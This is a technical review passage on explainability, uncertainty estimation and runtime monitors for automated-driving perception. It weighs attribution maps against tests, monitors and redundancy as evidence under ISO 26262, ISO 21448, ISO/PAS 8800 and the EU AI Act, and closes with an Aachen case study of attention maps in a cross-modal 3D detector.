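Besides confidence, a detector can provide an estimate of its uncertainty about a box's position without any explanation method. *Ev-YOLO* (2026) trains a 2D detector to produce this estimate in the same pass as the box. The paper reports that the estimate reliably separates correct from wrong detections, and does so even better on unfamiliar data.

Patel and Jung (2026) measured a drawback of using such estimates in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*. They ran several separately trained copies of PointPillars on the same scans and treated disagreement between the copies as uncertainty. One of their two indicators is one minus the average overlap between the copies' boxes. If three copies draw boxes for the same car with pairwise overlaps of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, the average is 0.7 and the uncertainty is 0.3. The system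 rejects any detection whose uncertainty exceeds a threshold, which developers choose to keep the share of wrong detections among the accepted ones below a set limit.

A threshold chosen under one condition did not always work under another. When results were counted frame by frame, some thresholds chosen on nearby cars let through too many false detections at long range, and some chosen in clear weather did so in rain. AUROC didn't fall in rain, because the indicator still ranked right and wrong detections as well as before, but those thresholds were now in the wrong place. A monitor in a car has to use a fixed threshold, and none of the AUROCs in the table above show whether one will keep working when conditions change.

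Some thresholds still kept the share of false detections within the limit after the condition changed, but they also rejected most of the correct detections. A threshold can easily meet this limit by accepting almost no detections.

Patel and Jung also ran the test with whole recordings as the unit, because consecutive frames are nearly copies of each other. On that count neither KITTI nor nuScenes held enough data to show that any limit was met, or that it was broken. The arithmetic is unforgiving. Even if no false detection ever gets through, showing that their average share is at most 1%, with a 5% chance of being wrong, takes $n$ independent recordings such that

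$$(1 - 0.01)^n \le 0.05$$

which gives $n = 299$. All of nuScenes has 1,000 scenes, and only some of them are in rain.

An explanation could be useful here if it let the system identify which condition had changed. The fuzzy-rule monitor in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* attempts roughly this. It sorted camera images from BDD100K, a large driving dataset, into ten groups by weather, scene, time of day and image quality, and labelled two of the groups unreliable. One contains dark, low-contrast images of city streets on clear nights, which makes sense. The other contains daytime images of city streets under overcast skies, with particular values for brightness and contrast, while daytime images of snowy city streets are labelled reliable.

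A safety assessor can read the rules and ask why cloud should be worse than snow, which no one can do with a monitor made of 2,000 activity statistics. This is an advantage even if the rules turn out to be wrong.

The monitor did badly as an alarm, though. Within the conditions the rules allow, the detector missed something in about 41% of the frames, and the monitor caught about 4% of the frames with misses. About 55% of its alarms were right, compared with about 41% for a monitor that raised alarms at random. In the harder test, which counted only misses that could lead to hitting a stopped car, it caught none.

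The paper's abstract nevertheless claims a larger safety gain than other monitors while keeping the system available. The availability claim is fair, because a monitor that rarely raises an alarm rarely interrupts the system. The paper attributes the low safety gain to the worst conditions having already been ruled out, which is hard to reconcile with misses in 41% of what remained. The test probably included only about 11 hazardous misses, though, which is too few to conclude much about any monitor. The combined total of caught and uncaught errors also differs between monitors in the paper's tables, although by the paper's definitions it should be the same for all of them.

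### What developers have found with maps

Developers have time, recordings and the ground-truth bounding boxes, so they should benefit most from explanations. In a survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 18 of 34 respondents had used explanations to debug a model.

Some individual explanations are useful. PointPillars once misclassified a trailer as a car, and the map by Schinagl and colleagues traced the error to the trailer's licence plate, which reflects the laser strongly. Like the dumpster with its supposed roof rail, this gives an engineer something to test. They can delete the points on the plate and run the detector again to see whether the "car" disappears. If it does, they can add trailers to the training data or train with less weight on reflectivity.

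These cases show that a map can suggest a cause, but not how often it does. The method's developers picked the examples, and they knew the detector well. Nobody counted the false detections for which the map showed nothing helpful, or showed the trailer error to an engineer without a map. An engineer who saw the detector mistake a trailer for a car might well have thought of the licence plate anyway.

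Liu and colleagues averaged their maps separately for correct and false detections on KITTI, and the two sets looked alike. They conclude that the detector reports a false object because it has found a pattern like that of a real one. Even if they are right, an engineer examining a false pedestrian detection would see a map that looks like one for a real pedestrian.

Simple counting was more informative. The false detections had about a third of the point density of the correct ones and more stray points around them. The correct detections included about 7 cars for every pedestrian, while the false ones included fewer than 2. An engineer could get all of this from the boxes and the raw scans, and it makes pedestrians with few points the clear priority.

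XC did separate real from false boxes, but the two results can be reconciled. The teams used different explanation methods on different kinds of output. An average also hides differences between individual maps, and a computer can detect a shift in where the attribution lies that a person would overlook. If that explains the discrepancy, developers may get more from statistics computed over thousands of maps than from looking at them one by one.

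Classifying errors by their cause inside the detector, as Miller and colleagues did, can also be more useful than a map, because the engineer then knows which component to examine.

Several teams found faults in the data without looking for them. Keser and colleagues checked more than 50 "hallucinated" objects that their monitor had let pass and found that most were real objects with missing or inaccurate labels. Keser and Knoll show two false alarms that their monitor raised for a similar reason, because the annotators had left out distant vehicles and a bicycle.

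Better labels are a practical and probably underrated benefit, but the explanation contributed little to them. In both cases, people found the bad labels by checking where a monitor's output differed from the labels, and any reasonably good second model would produce such differences.

Maps can also mislead developers, and the risk is greatest when a map confirms what they expected. The tidy maps from Integrated Gradients illustrate this risk. So does the disagreement between FFAM and *OccAM's Laser* over SECOND, because a team that tried only one of them could work for weeks collecting the wrong data.

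### People in the car

The first problem for a test driver is that the monitor from Yatbaz and colleagues would sound so many alarms that a driver would switch it off or stop listening. Their test set amounts to about 50 minutes of driving. At the setting that catches 95% of the frames with a missed road user, the monitor would sound for almost 40 of those minutes, and fewer than one alarm in five would be right. At the setting that catches half of those frames, it would sound for about 14 minutes, and about 27% of the alarms would be right.

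If such an alarm came with the explanation "possible missed pedestrian, right kerb", the driver could look and dismiss it in a moment. This monitor can't provide that explanation because it rates the whole frame and doesn't locate the miss. The location would probably help a driver more than any account of how the network reached its output.

Reading an explanation also takes time. At 50 km/h, a car covers 14 of the 24.8 metres to the pedestrian during a one-second glance at a screen. Even a correct, well-designed explanation could therefore delay a takeover, so experiments have to measure how quickly and how well people take over, and their mental workload, not just whether they liked the display.

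Explanations for passengers usually aim to increase trust. Measurements most easily go wrong here, because higher trust is good if the system deserves it but dangerous if it doesn't. In the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 20 of the 34 respondents named enhancing trust as a goal of their explanations.

Suppose a safety driver supervises 100 manoeuvres, of which 90 are right and 10 are wrong, and decides each time whether to let the car continue. These invented figures show what a persuasive explanation might do:

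| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right manoeuvres allowed (of 90) | 80 | 89 |
| Wrong manoeuvres allowed (of 10) | 5 | 9 |
| Correct decisions (of 100) | 85 | 90 |
| Errors caught (of 10) | 5 | 1 |

With the explanation, the driver stops one dangerous manoeuvre instead of five. The explanation would still look like a success in a study that reported only that trust rose, needless interventions fell, and the share of correct decisions rose from 85% to 90%. To detect the missed dangers, researchers must include errors by the car in the experiment and report the driver's decisions on those errors separately.

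It should also include wrong explanations, because real systems will produce them. If the car brakes for a pedestrian and the screen shows "red light ahead", a passenger may lose trust in a car that did the right thing. It is worse if a driving model misses a cyclist and its explanation describes a clear road, because a driver who relies on these explanations then has another reason not to check the road.

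The monitor experiments above can't stand in for an experiment with drivers, because they only scored alarms against labels.

### What a fair test would measure

Moshkovitz and colleagues want researchers to evaluate explanations by how useful they are for a particular task, such as debugging or auditing, using methods that range from interviews to controlled experiments. Such an experiment isn't hard to design for the pedestrian detector.

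A team would take several copies of the detector and plant a known fault in some of them, for example by training one on data in which pedestrians nearly always stand beside a parked van. Each engineer would then have an hour to decide whether a copy has a fault and what it is. Half the engineers would have attribution maps. The other half would have only the usual tools, which should include confidence scores and point counts because the maps need to outperform them. The copies without a fault are needed because an engineer who always reports a fault would otherwise never be wrong about whether one exists.

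The error-detection rate is the share of planted faults that engineers find, reported together with the faults they wrongly report in healthy copies. Time to diagnosis is measured until they name the right cause, which is stricter than noticing that something is wrong. Correct reliance means accepting the detector's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong, as in the table for the safety driver.

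Testing whether engineers can predict the model takes a further step, in which the team shows them new scenes and asks whether the detector will find the pedestrian. An engineer who has understood the fault should expect the detector to have trouble where there is no van. This is perhaps the best test of understanding, because a map that merely looks right doesn't help an engineer pass it. But an engineer could also pass without any explanation, after seeing enough of the detector's mistakes, so the group without maps is needed here as well.

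Few researchers run such tests, perhaps because user studies cost more and take longer than computer experiments, as Moshkovitz and colleagues suggest anecdotally. A rough sample-size calculation supports this. If engineers find 50% of the faults without maps and 70% with them, a large effect, a study needs about 93 engineers per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, assuming each engineer judges one detector. Few laboratories can recruit 186 people who know LiDAR perception. Giving each engineer several detectors reduces the number needed, but the study then has to account for engineers improving with practice.

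Incentives presumably also help explain why user studies are rare. A paper that proposes a new map can be published with a deletion curve and some attractive figures, while a user study adds months and might show that the map doesn't help. Only about one in nine of the conference papers in the same team's count claimed a user study. All 34 survey respondents had used explanations in a project, but just four had tested them on users.

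Task-based tests that need no volunteers are cheaper and deserve more attention. *XC* is one example, with a clear task, a large dataset and strong competing methods in the same table. Researchers could run any new attribution method for 3D detectors through the same test in a few days of computing. The test would show only whether the map contains information about errors, and an engineer might still fail to see it. But a map that does no better than a count of laser points at this task would need some other justification.

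### After an accident

The case for using explanations in accident investigations is fairly strong, even though their benefit would be hard to measure. After a car hits a pedestrian, investigators have to find out why it didn't react. Serious accidents are rare and each is different, so a controlled trial isn't practical. *InfoCons* and the framework by Omeiza and colleagues both name accidents as a reason for explanations, but the benefit is an expectation and not a reported result.

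Most of the obstacles described so far are smaller here. The investigator can wait 75 seconds or even a week for a map. The pedestrian's true position is known, so the investigator can supply the missing box by hand. The investigator can also run several methods on the same scan and test any cause they suggest by removing it.

This works only if the car kept its sensor data, which can't be recreated. The car should record that data rather than explanations, which can be computed later, when there may be better methods. At the nuScenes LiDAR's full rate and 16 bytes per point, the LiDAR data from the last 30 seconds before a crash takes up about 670 megabytes, less than the attention weights of the Cross Modal Transformer would need for a single scan.

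The record must also identify the exact version of the network, since Spieker and colleagues found that equally accurate models can rank the evidence quite differently. If the detector carries information forward from earlier frames, the record must either include that information or start early enough to rebuild it. The record should also include time stamps. If a lagging clock put the pedestrian at 27 metres, the time stamps could reveal the lag, and the investigator might not need a map.

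Hindsight is the main danger, because the investigator already knows there was a pedestrian and will readily accept a map that seems to show why the car missed them. A manufacturer facing a claim also has its own reasons to prefer some maps over others. It might, for instance, prefer one that suggests heavy rain caused the miss to one that suggests a gap in the training data did. Both sides could test the rain explanation by removing the rain from the recorded scan and running it through the same network again. Whether the pedestrian then appears in the network's list of detected objects matters more than the map.

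## What safety standards, regulators and law accept as evidence

Before a car goes on sale, an assessor has to judge whether it will miss few enough pedestrians, whereas a crash investigator has to find out why it missed a particular one. The manufacturer's argument that the car will miss few enough is called the safety case, and it currently relies mostly on tests, monitors and backup systems. Explanations play a small part in it, and the main document on AI safety in road vehicles covers explainability in an annex of guidance.

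### From hazard to evidence

A safety case starts with a hazard, such as the car failing to brake for a pedestrian who steps off the kerb. Engineers then derive what perception must achieve to prevent it. If a car travels at 50 km/h (13.9 metres per second), reacts within half a second and brakes at 6 metres per second squared, it needs

$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a} = 13.9 \times 0.5 + \frac{13.9^2}{2 \times 6} \approx 23\ \text{m}$$

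to stop. Detecting the pedestrian at 24.8 metres leaves less than two metres to spare. If the detector reports 27 metres, the margin looks like four, and the planner might brake too gently. The detector therefore needs at least a minimum detection range, a limit on position error and a limit on false detections, because needless hard braking causes rear-end collisions. Each requirement needs evidence that the detector meets it.

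An explanation could suggest what to test. If an attribution map indicates that the detector relies on the gap in the ground points behind a pedestrian, the team can test the detector on surfaces that return few laser points. The test results then go into the safety case, and it hardly matters whether the map was right. An explanation could also serve as evidence itself, for example that the detector recognises pedestrians by valid cues. In that case, somebody has to show that the map is right.

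### Three standards for one missed pedestrian

ISO 26262 covers failures of electrical and electronic systems, such as a memory fault that deletes a pedestrian from the object list. The standard rates a hazard by how severe the injuries could be, how often the situation arises and how well a driver could control it. The result is an integrity level from A to D, or no level for low-risk combinations.

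ISO 21448, the standard for "safety of the intended functionality", covers hazards that come from the limits of a design or from foreseeable misuse. It applies, for example, when every component works as designed but the network still misses a pedestrian.

A function can have no integrity level under ISO 26262 and still be dangerous. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Qualcomm in which a perception system misclassifies a road as suitable for hands-off driving and the driver lets go of the wheel. The ISO 26262 analysis assigned no integrity level because the driver remains responsible, but the ISO 21448 analysis found that the same error could cause severe injuries. The team assumed for the example that the remaining risk was too high, and added a requirement for a second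 source of data from diverse sensing, rather than an explanation, to confirm that the car is where the function may operate.

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, published in December 2024, adapts both standards to AI. In the battery case study *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025), ISO/PAS 8800 covers the AI system and its models, while ISO 26262 still covers the conventional parts. ISO/PAS 8800 sets no detailed requirements for how safe an AI system must be or how to build it because, according to its introduction, AI has too many uses and changes too fast. Manufacturers instead have to construct a safety argument for each project. The document is also a publicly available specification, which is less settled than a full International Standard. A full standard, *Road Vehicles — AI Safety*, the first part of a planned series, entered ISO's work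 programme only on 7 October 2026.

### What ISO/PAS 8800 says about explainability

*Output Type Before Quality* (Priyadershi, Pitale et al., 2026) reports that Annex D of ISO/PAS 8800 lists explainability as a safety-related property of AI systems. The annex is marked "informative", so it offers guidance but sets no requirements. No heading in ISO/PAS 8800's published table of contents mentions explainability.

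The specification may also cover attribution maps. In ISO's August 2024 draft, an annex of measures that developers can choose from had a short entry on "Attention or saliency maps" and another on interpretable features. The final edition kept that annex, which is also informative, but the edition's contents list is less detailed than the draft's and doesn't show whether the two entries remain.

Some papers make much stronger claims. *A Task-Agnostic Algebraic Integrity Metric for Event-Camera Streams* (2026) proposes a correlation score that raises an alarm when part of a camera's data looks wrong. It claims that the score satisfies the "explainability requirements" of section 6.3 by construction. According to the contents list, section 6.3 maps terms between ISO 26262, another ISO/IEC standard and ISO/PAS 8800. The score is easy to calculate and check, which makes it useful in a monitor.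 But a low score could mean either a faulty pixel or an unexpected obstacle, so someone still has to identify the cause.

The case for using explanations is stronger where the specification deals with causes. It requires developers to trace safety requirements either to requirements from the wider vehicle or to the factors and root causes behind the AI system's weaknesses. It also requires them to look for the root causes of gaps in their data. An explanation might help with both tasks, but so might a controlled test or a careful review of the recordings.

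### A stop-sign detector, from requirement to test

Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, works through an example for the British standards body BSI. The component finds traffic signs in camera images, and the example concentrates on stop signs:

| Step | What the example specifies |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The car misses a stop sign, or stops for one that isn't there |
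| Safety requirements | Correct detection in 95% of frames within 80 metres, a limit on false detections, and a position error of at most 1.2 metres |
| Requirement on the model | A mean average precision of at least 0.90, across set ranges of rain, fog, glare, light, obstruction and damage to the sign |
| Requirements on the data | Relevant, accurately labelled, balanced between signs, and complete across those conditions |
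| Evidence | Data checks, a development log, and tests on data collected by people who didn't build the model |

The evidence listed in the text includes no attribution map or other explanation. This shows that a specialist in safety cases can construct a recognisable argument without one. Hawkins notes that the example leaves out some of the specification's requirements, so the omission doesn't prove that an assessor would reject an explanation as evidence.

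One weakness in the argument is that an overall detection rate doesn't show how the misses are distributed. At 50 km/h, a car covers the last 80 metres before a sign in about 5.8 seconds, which gives a detector running at ten frames a second 58 chances to detect it. If misses are random, a 95% detection rate is more than enough. But a detector that detects 19 of 20 signs in every frame and never detects the twentieth also scores 95%. Counting misses per sign instead of per frame would reveal the problem, and an explanation might then help identify what is different about the missed sign.

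The data requirements are hard to meet. The six conditions have 1,728 combinations, and the data should represent every viable one. The dataset has about 52,000 images in 43 classes, or about 1,200 per class. Even if many combinations never occur on a real road, some that do will have very few images.

The images also come from Germany, although the car is meant for British roads. The checks compare the two cameras and remove signs that Britain doesn't use, but they don't cover the side of the road on which signs stand. Germans drive on the right, so most of their signs are on the right, and a detector might have learned to expect them there. An attribution map could suggest this problem, but a test on British images would show whether it exists.

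### Model cards and data cards

A regulator who knew only that the detector had passed its tests would not know about the German images. A data card is a short, structured record of where a dataset came from, what it contains and what is missing. A model card is a similar record of a trained model's intended use, performance under different conditions and known limits.

For Hawkins's detector, the data card would list the country, the merged classes of wildlife signs, the thinned-out speed limit signs and the synthetic rain, fog and glare. The model card would state that training started from a network built for an autonomous truck, and that the chosen model kept its required precision only up to a haze level of 0.5 on the test's scale. A regulator could act on that limit, for instance by restricting the function in fog.

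The work products that Hawkins lists already include most of this information, so a card would mainly make it easier to find and compare. ISO/IEC 12792 (2025) provides a common vocabulary for such disclosures. It lists topics to cover, including inputs and outputs, logging, limitations and test measures, but doesn't set a level of quality.

Model cards can be misleading, because the developer writes them and can choose flattering averages. But a reader can check a statement such as "all images come from Germany" against the files much more easily than they can check whether a heat map is faithful. If a safety case includes attribution maps, the model card is the natural place to record the method, its settings and the exact network version.

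### The AI Act, the UN and aviation

The EU AI Act's transparency and human oversight duties don't apply directly to automated vehicles. Papers on explainable driving often suggest that they do by calling these vehicles high-risk systems under the Act, a label that may well be correct. The Act, as adopted in 2024, lists vehicle type approval in Section B of Annex I, along with civil aviation and rail. Under Article 2(2), only a few of the Act's provisions apply to high-risk AI in those products, and they don't include Article 13 on transparency or Article 14 on human oversight.

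The AI Act's high-risk requirements can still reach cars later, because Articles 107 and 109 amend EU vehicle law so that the European Commission must take those requirements into account when it writes new rules on AI safety components. A carmaker's obligations would begin on the date set in those rules, not on the Act's own deadlines for high-risk systems. Even then, Article 13 requires that users can interpret a system's output and have suitable instructions. A clear display and a good manual might meet that requirement without explaining how the network detected a pedestrian.

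UN Regulation No. 157, which covers level 3 automated lane keeping, relies on similar evidence to the ISO standards. Authorities audit the manufacturer's safety concept and test the vehicle on a track and on the road. The car must also record certain events, including when the system is switched on and when it prompts the driver to take over. This record helps to establish whether the driver or the system was in control, but it doesn't show why perception failed to detect a person. UN negotiators have since drafted a broader regulation for automated driving systems that gives the safety case a central role.

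Aviation guidance defines the role of explanation more clearly. The EU's aviation regulator, EASA, set explainability objectives in its 2024 guidance on machine learning, under which applicants have to identify who needs an explanation and why. The guidance separates explanations for developers, certifiers and investigators from those that a pilot or controller uses during operation. An earlier report by EASA and the company Daedalean, CoDANN II, devoted a chapter to explainability, covering users' needs and methods for explaining whole systems and single outputs.

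One likely reason for the difference is that EASA's guidance concentrates on AI that assists or works with a trained person, such as a pilot who has to decide whether to follow its advice. A driverless car has nobody in that position, so aviation's approach transfers best to engineers and investigators.

### The case for explanations as evidence

Tests cover only the cases that somebody tried, so engineers normally gain confidence in a system partly by examining its design. *What's Really Different with AI?* (2025) points out that AI elements make this difficult. Supporters of explanations argue that a reliable account of how the detector works could support claims about untested cases.

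Priyadershi and colleagues, who work at NVIDIA, make a more specific argument. They derived 19 criteria for evidence from ISO 26262, ISO 21448, ISO/PAS 8800 and AMLAS, a method from the University of York for assuring machine learning. Then they asked whether each type of explanation could satisfy each criterion in principle, however well or badly someone implements it:

| Type of explanation | Satisfies | Partly satisfies | Fails |
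|---|---|---|---|
| Structural causal model | 16 | 3 | 0 |
| Causal tracing | 9 | 7 | 3 |
| Counterfactual | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| SHAP (Shapley values) | 4 | 6 | 9 |
| Written reasons from a driving model | 3 | 9 | 7 |
| Grad-CAM | 2 | 3 | 14 |

A structural causal model connects variables with arrows from cause to effect and uses equations to give the size of each effect. According to the paper, safety analysis under ISO/PAS 8800 requires a causal chain from a triggering condition, such as glare, to a dangerous action. A heat map or a ranked list of features doesn't show what causes what, so it can't represent that chain. The paper concludes that causal explanations are necessary for identifying hazards, managing data and investigating incidents.

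The distinction between a ranking and a chain of causes is useful, and it should discourage anyone from submitting heat maps as a hazard analysis. But the conclusion goes too far, because it depends on reading "cause" in the standards in a strict statistical sense. The paper acknowledges that other readings would favour no particular method, and engineers have long drawn cause-and-effect chains by hand. The team also scored the methods without outside raters, and its scoring gives a causal model full marks for including causal links, even if their direction is wrong.

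The team's own experiment shows why that matters. The team applied seven kinds of image damage, such as fog and brightness changes, to 1,996 driving clips and measured how far a driving model's path moved. The fitted causal model detected an effect for only three of the seven, or four with a looser statistical threshold. A plain comparison of clean and damaged clips detected an effect for all seven.

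Priyadershi and colleagues added the damage themselves, so comparing the same clips with and without it measures what the damage caused. They call this comparison correlational, but it is an ordinary controlled test and gave better causal evidence than the causal explanation did. The maps in *OccAM's Laser* also come from interventions, so Grad-CAM's poor score shouldn't be extended to every attribution map.

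### The case for tests, monitors and redundancy

ISO/IEC TR 5469, a general technical report on AI in safety functions, supports the opposing view. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) reproduces the report unchanged. The report says that heat maps of a network's internal nodes can help engineers understand a decision, especially an unexpected one. But an explanation taken from the middle layers is "not alone sufficient for justifying safe behaviour", because unexplained processing in other layers can invalidate it. The report also warns that an explanation can be clear and coherent but inaccurate.

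It describes several alternatives. A monitor can detect unusual inputs or outputs and switch to a simpler backup. A conventional program can keep the network's output within safe limits. A system can combine the outputs of several different networks by voting. Statistical testing can put a confidence interval on the error rate. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) goes further and presents its run-time monitor as a verifiable safety mechanism under ISO 26262, with a traceable link from each safety goal to a formal rule, a verdict and a log entry.

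An assessor can test all of these without knowing why the network detected an object, but each rests on an assumption. A monitor can enforce only the rules written for it, and failing to detect a pedestrian may not break any of them. Statistical results hold only if the test data resemble real road conditions.

Redundancy needs failures that don't coincide, and the nuScenes figures from Cao and colleagues suggest that they often do. The camera detector missed 57.9% of pedestrians and the LiDAR detector missed 50.8%. If the misses were independent, both would miss

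$$0.579 \times 0.508 = 29.4\%$$

of them, but the actual figure was 37.1%. The strict matching rule inflates all these numbers. Still, someone who is far away or half hidden is hard for both sensors, so a safety case that simply multiplied the two miss rates would be too optimistic.

An explanation could help here by identifying what the shared misses have in common. The team could then test that condition and measure how often it occurs. Using explanations to suggest weaknesses and tests to establish how serious they are seems to be the most defensible approach at present. The opponents are right that an unvalidated map adds no evidence that the detector is safe, but they sometimes overlook that testers also need good ideas about where to look.

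### What an assessor would need from a map

Suppose a manufacturer wants to use attribution maps as evidence that its detector doesn't rely on a shortcut, such as parked vans beside pedestrians. Before seeing the maps, the assessor puts the chance of a shortcut at $p$. The maps reveal a shortcut with probability $h$ if there is one, and wrongly suggest one with probability $f$ if there isn't. If the maps look clean, the remaining chance of a shortcut is

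$$P = \frac{p(1-h)}{p(1-h) + (1-p)(1-f)}$$

With $p = 0.10$, $h = 0.80$ and $f = 0.20$, clean maps reduce the chance from 10% to 2.7%. With $h = 0.30$, they reduce it only to 8.9%. If $h$ equals $f$, the chance stays at 10%. An assessor who doesn't know $h$ and $f$ can't tell which case applies, and a deletion curve doesn't measure either one.

A manufacturer could estimate them with the same kind of planted-fault test that would show whether maps help engineers. If the people judging the maps spot 16 of 20 planted shortcuts, the estimate of $h$ is 80%, but the true value could plausibly be as low as 56%. With $h$ at 56% and $f$ unchanged, clean maps leave a 5.8% chance of a shortcut. The planted shortcuts should also resemble the ones the assessor fears, since a method that finds parked vans may overlook a gap in the ground.

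The evidence has to concern the network that will run in the car, because equally accurate versions can rely on different features. It also has to concern the right property, since a map explaining the class "pedestrian" does not explain the 24.8-metre distance used in the braking calculation. The scenes need to include the difficult conditions listed in the safety requirements, and pedestrians the network missed as well as those it detected. Current methods handle missed pedestrians badly.

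The software that draws explanation maps needs checking too. ISO/PAS 8800 has a clause on confidence in development tools, and the same concern applies here. If a team tests less because the maps look clean, a software bug that hides the model's reliance on a shortcut becomes a safety problem.

Finally, before looking at the maps, the manufacturer should decide what would count as a bad result and how it would respond to one. If a team keeps the maps that look reasonable as evidence and dismisses the odd ones as noise, the detector cannot fail the test, and an assessor should give those maps no weight.

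## One perception module followed from framework to prototype vehicle

Beemelmanns and colleagues at RWTH Aachen University tested a perception module on a public dataset and then ran a version of it in a research car. The dataset results are mostly good. But the version in the car differs from the one tested on the dataset in its sensors, grid, training data and numerical precision, and the team gives only one performance figure for it, its speed.

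The module comes from the EU project AIthena, which ran from November 2022 to October 2025, according to ika, the Aachen institute behind the module. AIthena's Use Case 1 aimed to make perception usable "where pedestrian detection is in the safety-critical path". It planned to use several types of sensor so that one could compensate if another failed.

The team took three measurable properties from the trustworthy AI frameworks: explainability, calibrated uncertainty and robustness. It left out privacy, fairness and effects on society because those depend largely on how people collect and manage the data. In SafeX's terms, the module provides auxiliary explanations and a screen for the user. The paper describes neither an interpretable monitor that checks the detector nor a fallback.

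### From 48 sets of weights to one map

The detector is the Cross Modal Transformer (CMT) by Yan and colleagues. It joins 32,400 LiDAR tokens and 24,000 image tokens into one list, and every object query draws on the whole list at once. The LiDAR grid covers 108 by 108 metres with 180 cells per side, so each cell is 60 centimetres wide, about the size of the pedestrian at the kerb.

The decoder has six layers with eight attention heads each, which gives every query 48 sets of attention weights. Beemelmanns and colleagues average them. If $A^{(\ell)}_{h,q,s}$ is the weight that query $q$ puts on token $s$ in layer $\ell$ and head $h$, the average is

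$$\bar A_{q,s} = \frac{1}{6 \times 8}\sum_{\ell=1}^{6}\sum_{h=1}^{8} A^{(\ell)}_{h,q,s}$$

They do this only for the highest-scoring queries whose confidence also exceeds a threshold. To draw a single map, they then give each token the largest average weight that any of these queries put on it:

$$M_s = \max_q \bar A_{q,s}$$

The result is a map of the whole scene, so a bright cell doesn't show which object it helped to detect. Brightness is also hard to compare between objects, because each query's weights add up to one. Suppose a car's query spreads 60% of its attention evenly over 20 cells, and a pedestrian's query spreads 60% evenly over two. The pedestrian's cells will be ten times brighter, even if the detector is no more confident about the pedestrian and relies no more on those cells.

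The confidence threshold also removes low-scoring candidates, as in the team's 2023 work. A second map, drawn only from candidates just under the threshold, would add little overhead and might be more useful to an engineer looking for missed pedestrians.

### What a sensor's share measures

The team also calculates how much of the attention goes to each of the seven sensors. For sensor $m$, with $F_m$ as the set of its tokens, the share is

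$$C_m = \frac{\sum_q \sum_{s \in F_m} \bar A_{q,s}}{\sum_q \sum_s \bar A_{q,s}}$$

Here is the calculation for one pedestrian, in an invented detector with only two layers and two heads:

| Set of weights | LiDAR | Front camera | Other five cameras |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, head 1 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Layer 1, head 2 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Layer 2, head 1 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Layer 2, head 2 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
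| Average | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |

In this example, the screen would show 60% for LiDAR and 30% for the front camera, making LiDAR look twice as important largely because it supplies more tokens. LiDAR supplies 57% of all the tokens in the Aachen detector, and each camera supplies about 7%. A query that weighted every token equally would therefore give LiDAR 57%, close to the 60% shown. The front camera's 30% is about four times its equal share.

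An attention share also doesn't measure a sensor's causal contribution. The first version of the detector that Yan and colleagues trained couldn't work without LiDAR, and no attention share would have revealed that. An operator who saw a camera share of 40% might wrongly assume the detector could run on cameras alone if the LiDAR failed.

Yan and colleagues also switched off the cameras one at a time. The detector's overall score fell by 0.7 points on average, and by 1.1 points without the front camera. Comparing losses like these with the attention shares would be a simple way to check the formula. The Aachen perturbation test can't replace that comparison because it masks the same fraction of the LiDAR grid and of every image, so it doesn't test whether one sensor mattered more than another.

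Another AIthena partner, the engineering company IDIADA, measures sensor contributions differently. Aranjuelo, Arnautovic and colleagues (2025), in *D3.3 Report on final AI algorithm development*, describe how it runs a separate detector for each sensor and combines the results with a Kalman filter. The filter predicts where an object should be, $x$, and corrects the prediction after each measurement $z$:

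$$\Delta x = K(z - Hx)$$

$H$ converts the prediction into the form the sensor measures, and the gain $K$ sets how much weight the filter gives that sensor. If the filter predicts the pedestrian at 24.8 metres, the camera measures 27.0 and the gain is 0.1, the camera moves the estimate by 0.22 metres. That number is the camera's actual effect on the estimate at that step, so it needs no faithfulness test. The filter can also flag disagreement between sensors. IDIADA's conflict score exceeded 4 in about 24% of frames when a car ahead left the lane, but in none when the test car simply followed another. However, the filter explains only how it combined the detections, so it can't show why a sensor's neural network missed the pedestrian.

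### Removing what the map ranks high and low

Beemelmanns and colleagues tested their maps on the detector itself, which the long dispute over attention makes necessary. They measured the damage with the nuScenes Detection Score (NDS), which gives half its weight to mean average precision (mAP) and half to five kinds of error $e_k$, in position, size, heading, speed and attributes such as whether a vehicle is parked:

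$$\text{NDS} = \frac{1}{10}\Big(5\,\text{mAP} + \sum_{k=1}^{5}\big(1 - \min(1, e_k)\big)\Big)$$

In the first test, they removed the regions with the most attention, deleting all LiDAR points in the chosen grid cells and painting the chosen pixels in the image's average colour. In the second, they removed the regions with the least attention. They repeated both with larger and larger fractions and calculated the area under each curve. The last column, which isn't in the paper, subtracts the first area from the second:

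| Map | High-attention regions removed (lower is better) | Low-attention regions removed (higher is better) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all layers | 12.22 | 65.65 | 53.43 |
| Last layer only | 11.21 | 64.61 | 53.40 |
| Largest weight in any layer | 12.89 | 65.52 | 52.63 |
| Grad-CAM | 17.34 | 60.45 | 43.11 |
| Random order | 52.19 | 52.47 | 0.28 |

The undamaged detector has an NDS of 0.729. If the areas are averages in percent, as their size suggests, a detector that never lost accuracy would score 72.9. Removing low-attention regions first would then preserve about 90% of the score on average, and removing high-attention regions first would preserve about 17%. The attention maps clearly contain information about which regions matter for detection, and more of it than the Grad-CAM maps do.

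The team chose the average of all layers because it gave the best trade-off between the two tests, but it beat the last layer by only 0.03 points, which is practically a tie. In their earlier camera-only work, Beemelmanns and colleagues had found the last layer clearly worse. The tie matters when memory is limited, because using only the last layer would cut the number of weights to store to a sixth.

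These results are weaker evidence of faithfulness than they look. The attention falls mostly on objects, and deleting the objects makes any detector fail. A map that coloured in the detector's own boxes might do very well on both tests without revealing anything about how the detector works, but the comparison doesn't include one. Random order is a much easier baseline to beat, because it scatters the deletions and leaves part of every object in place until late in the test.

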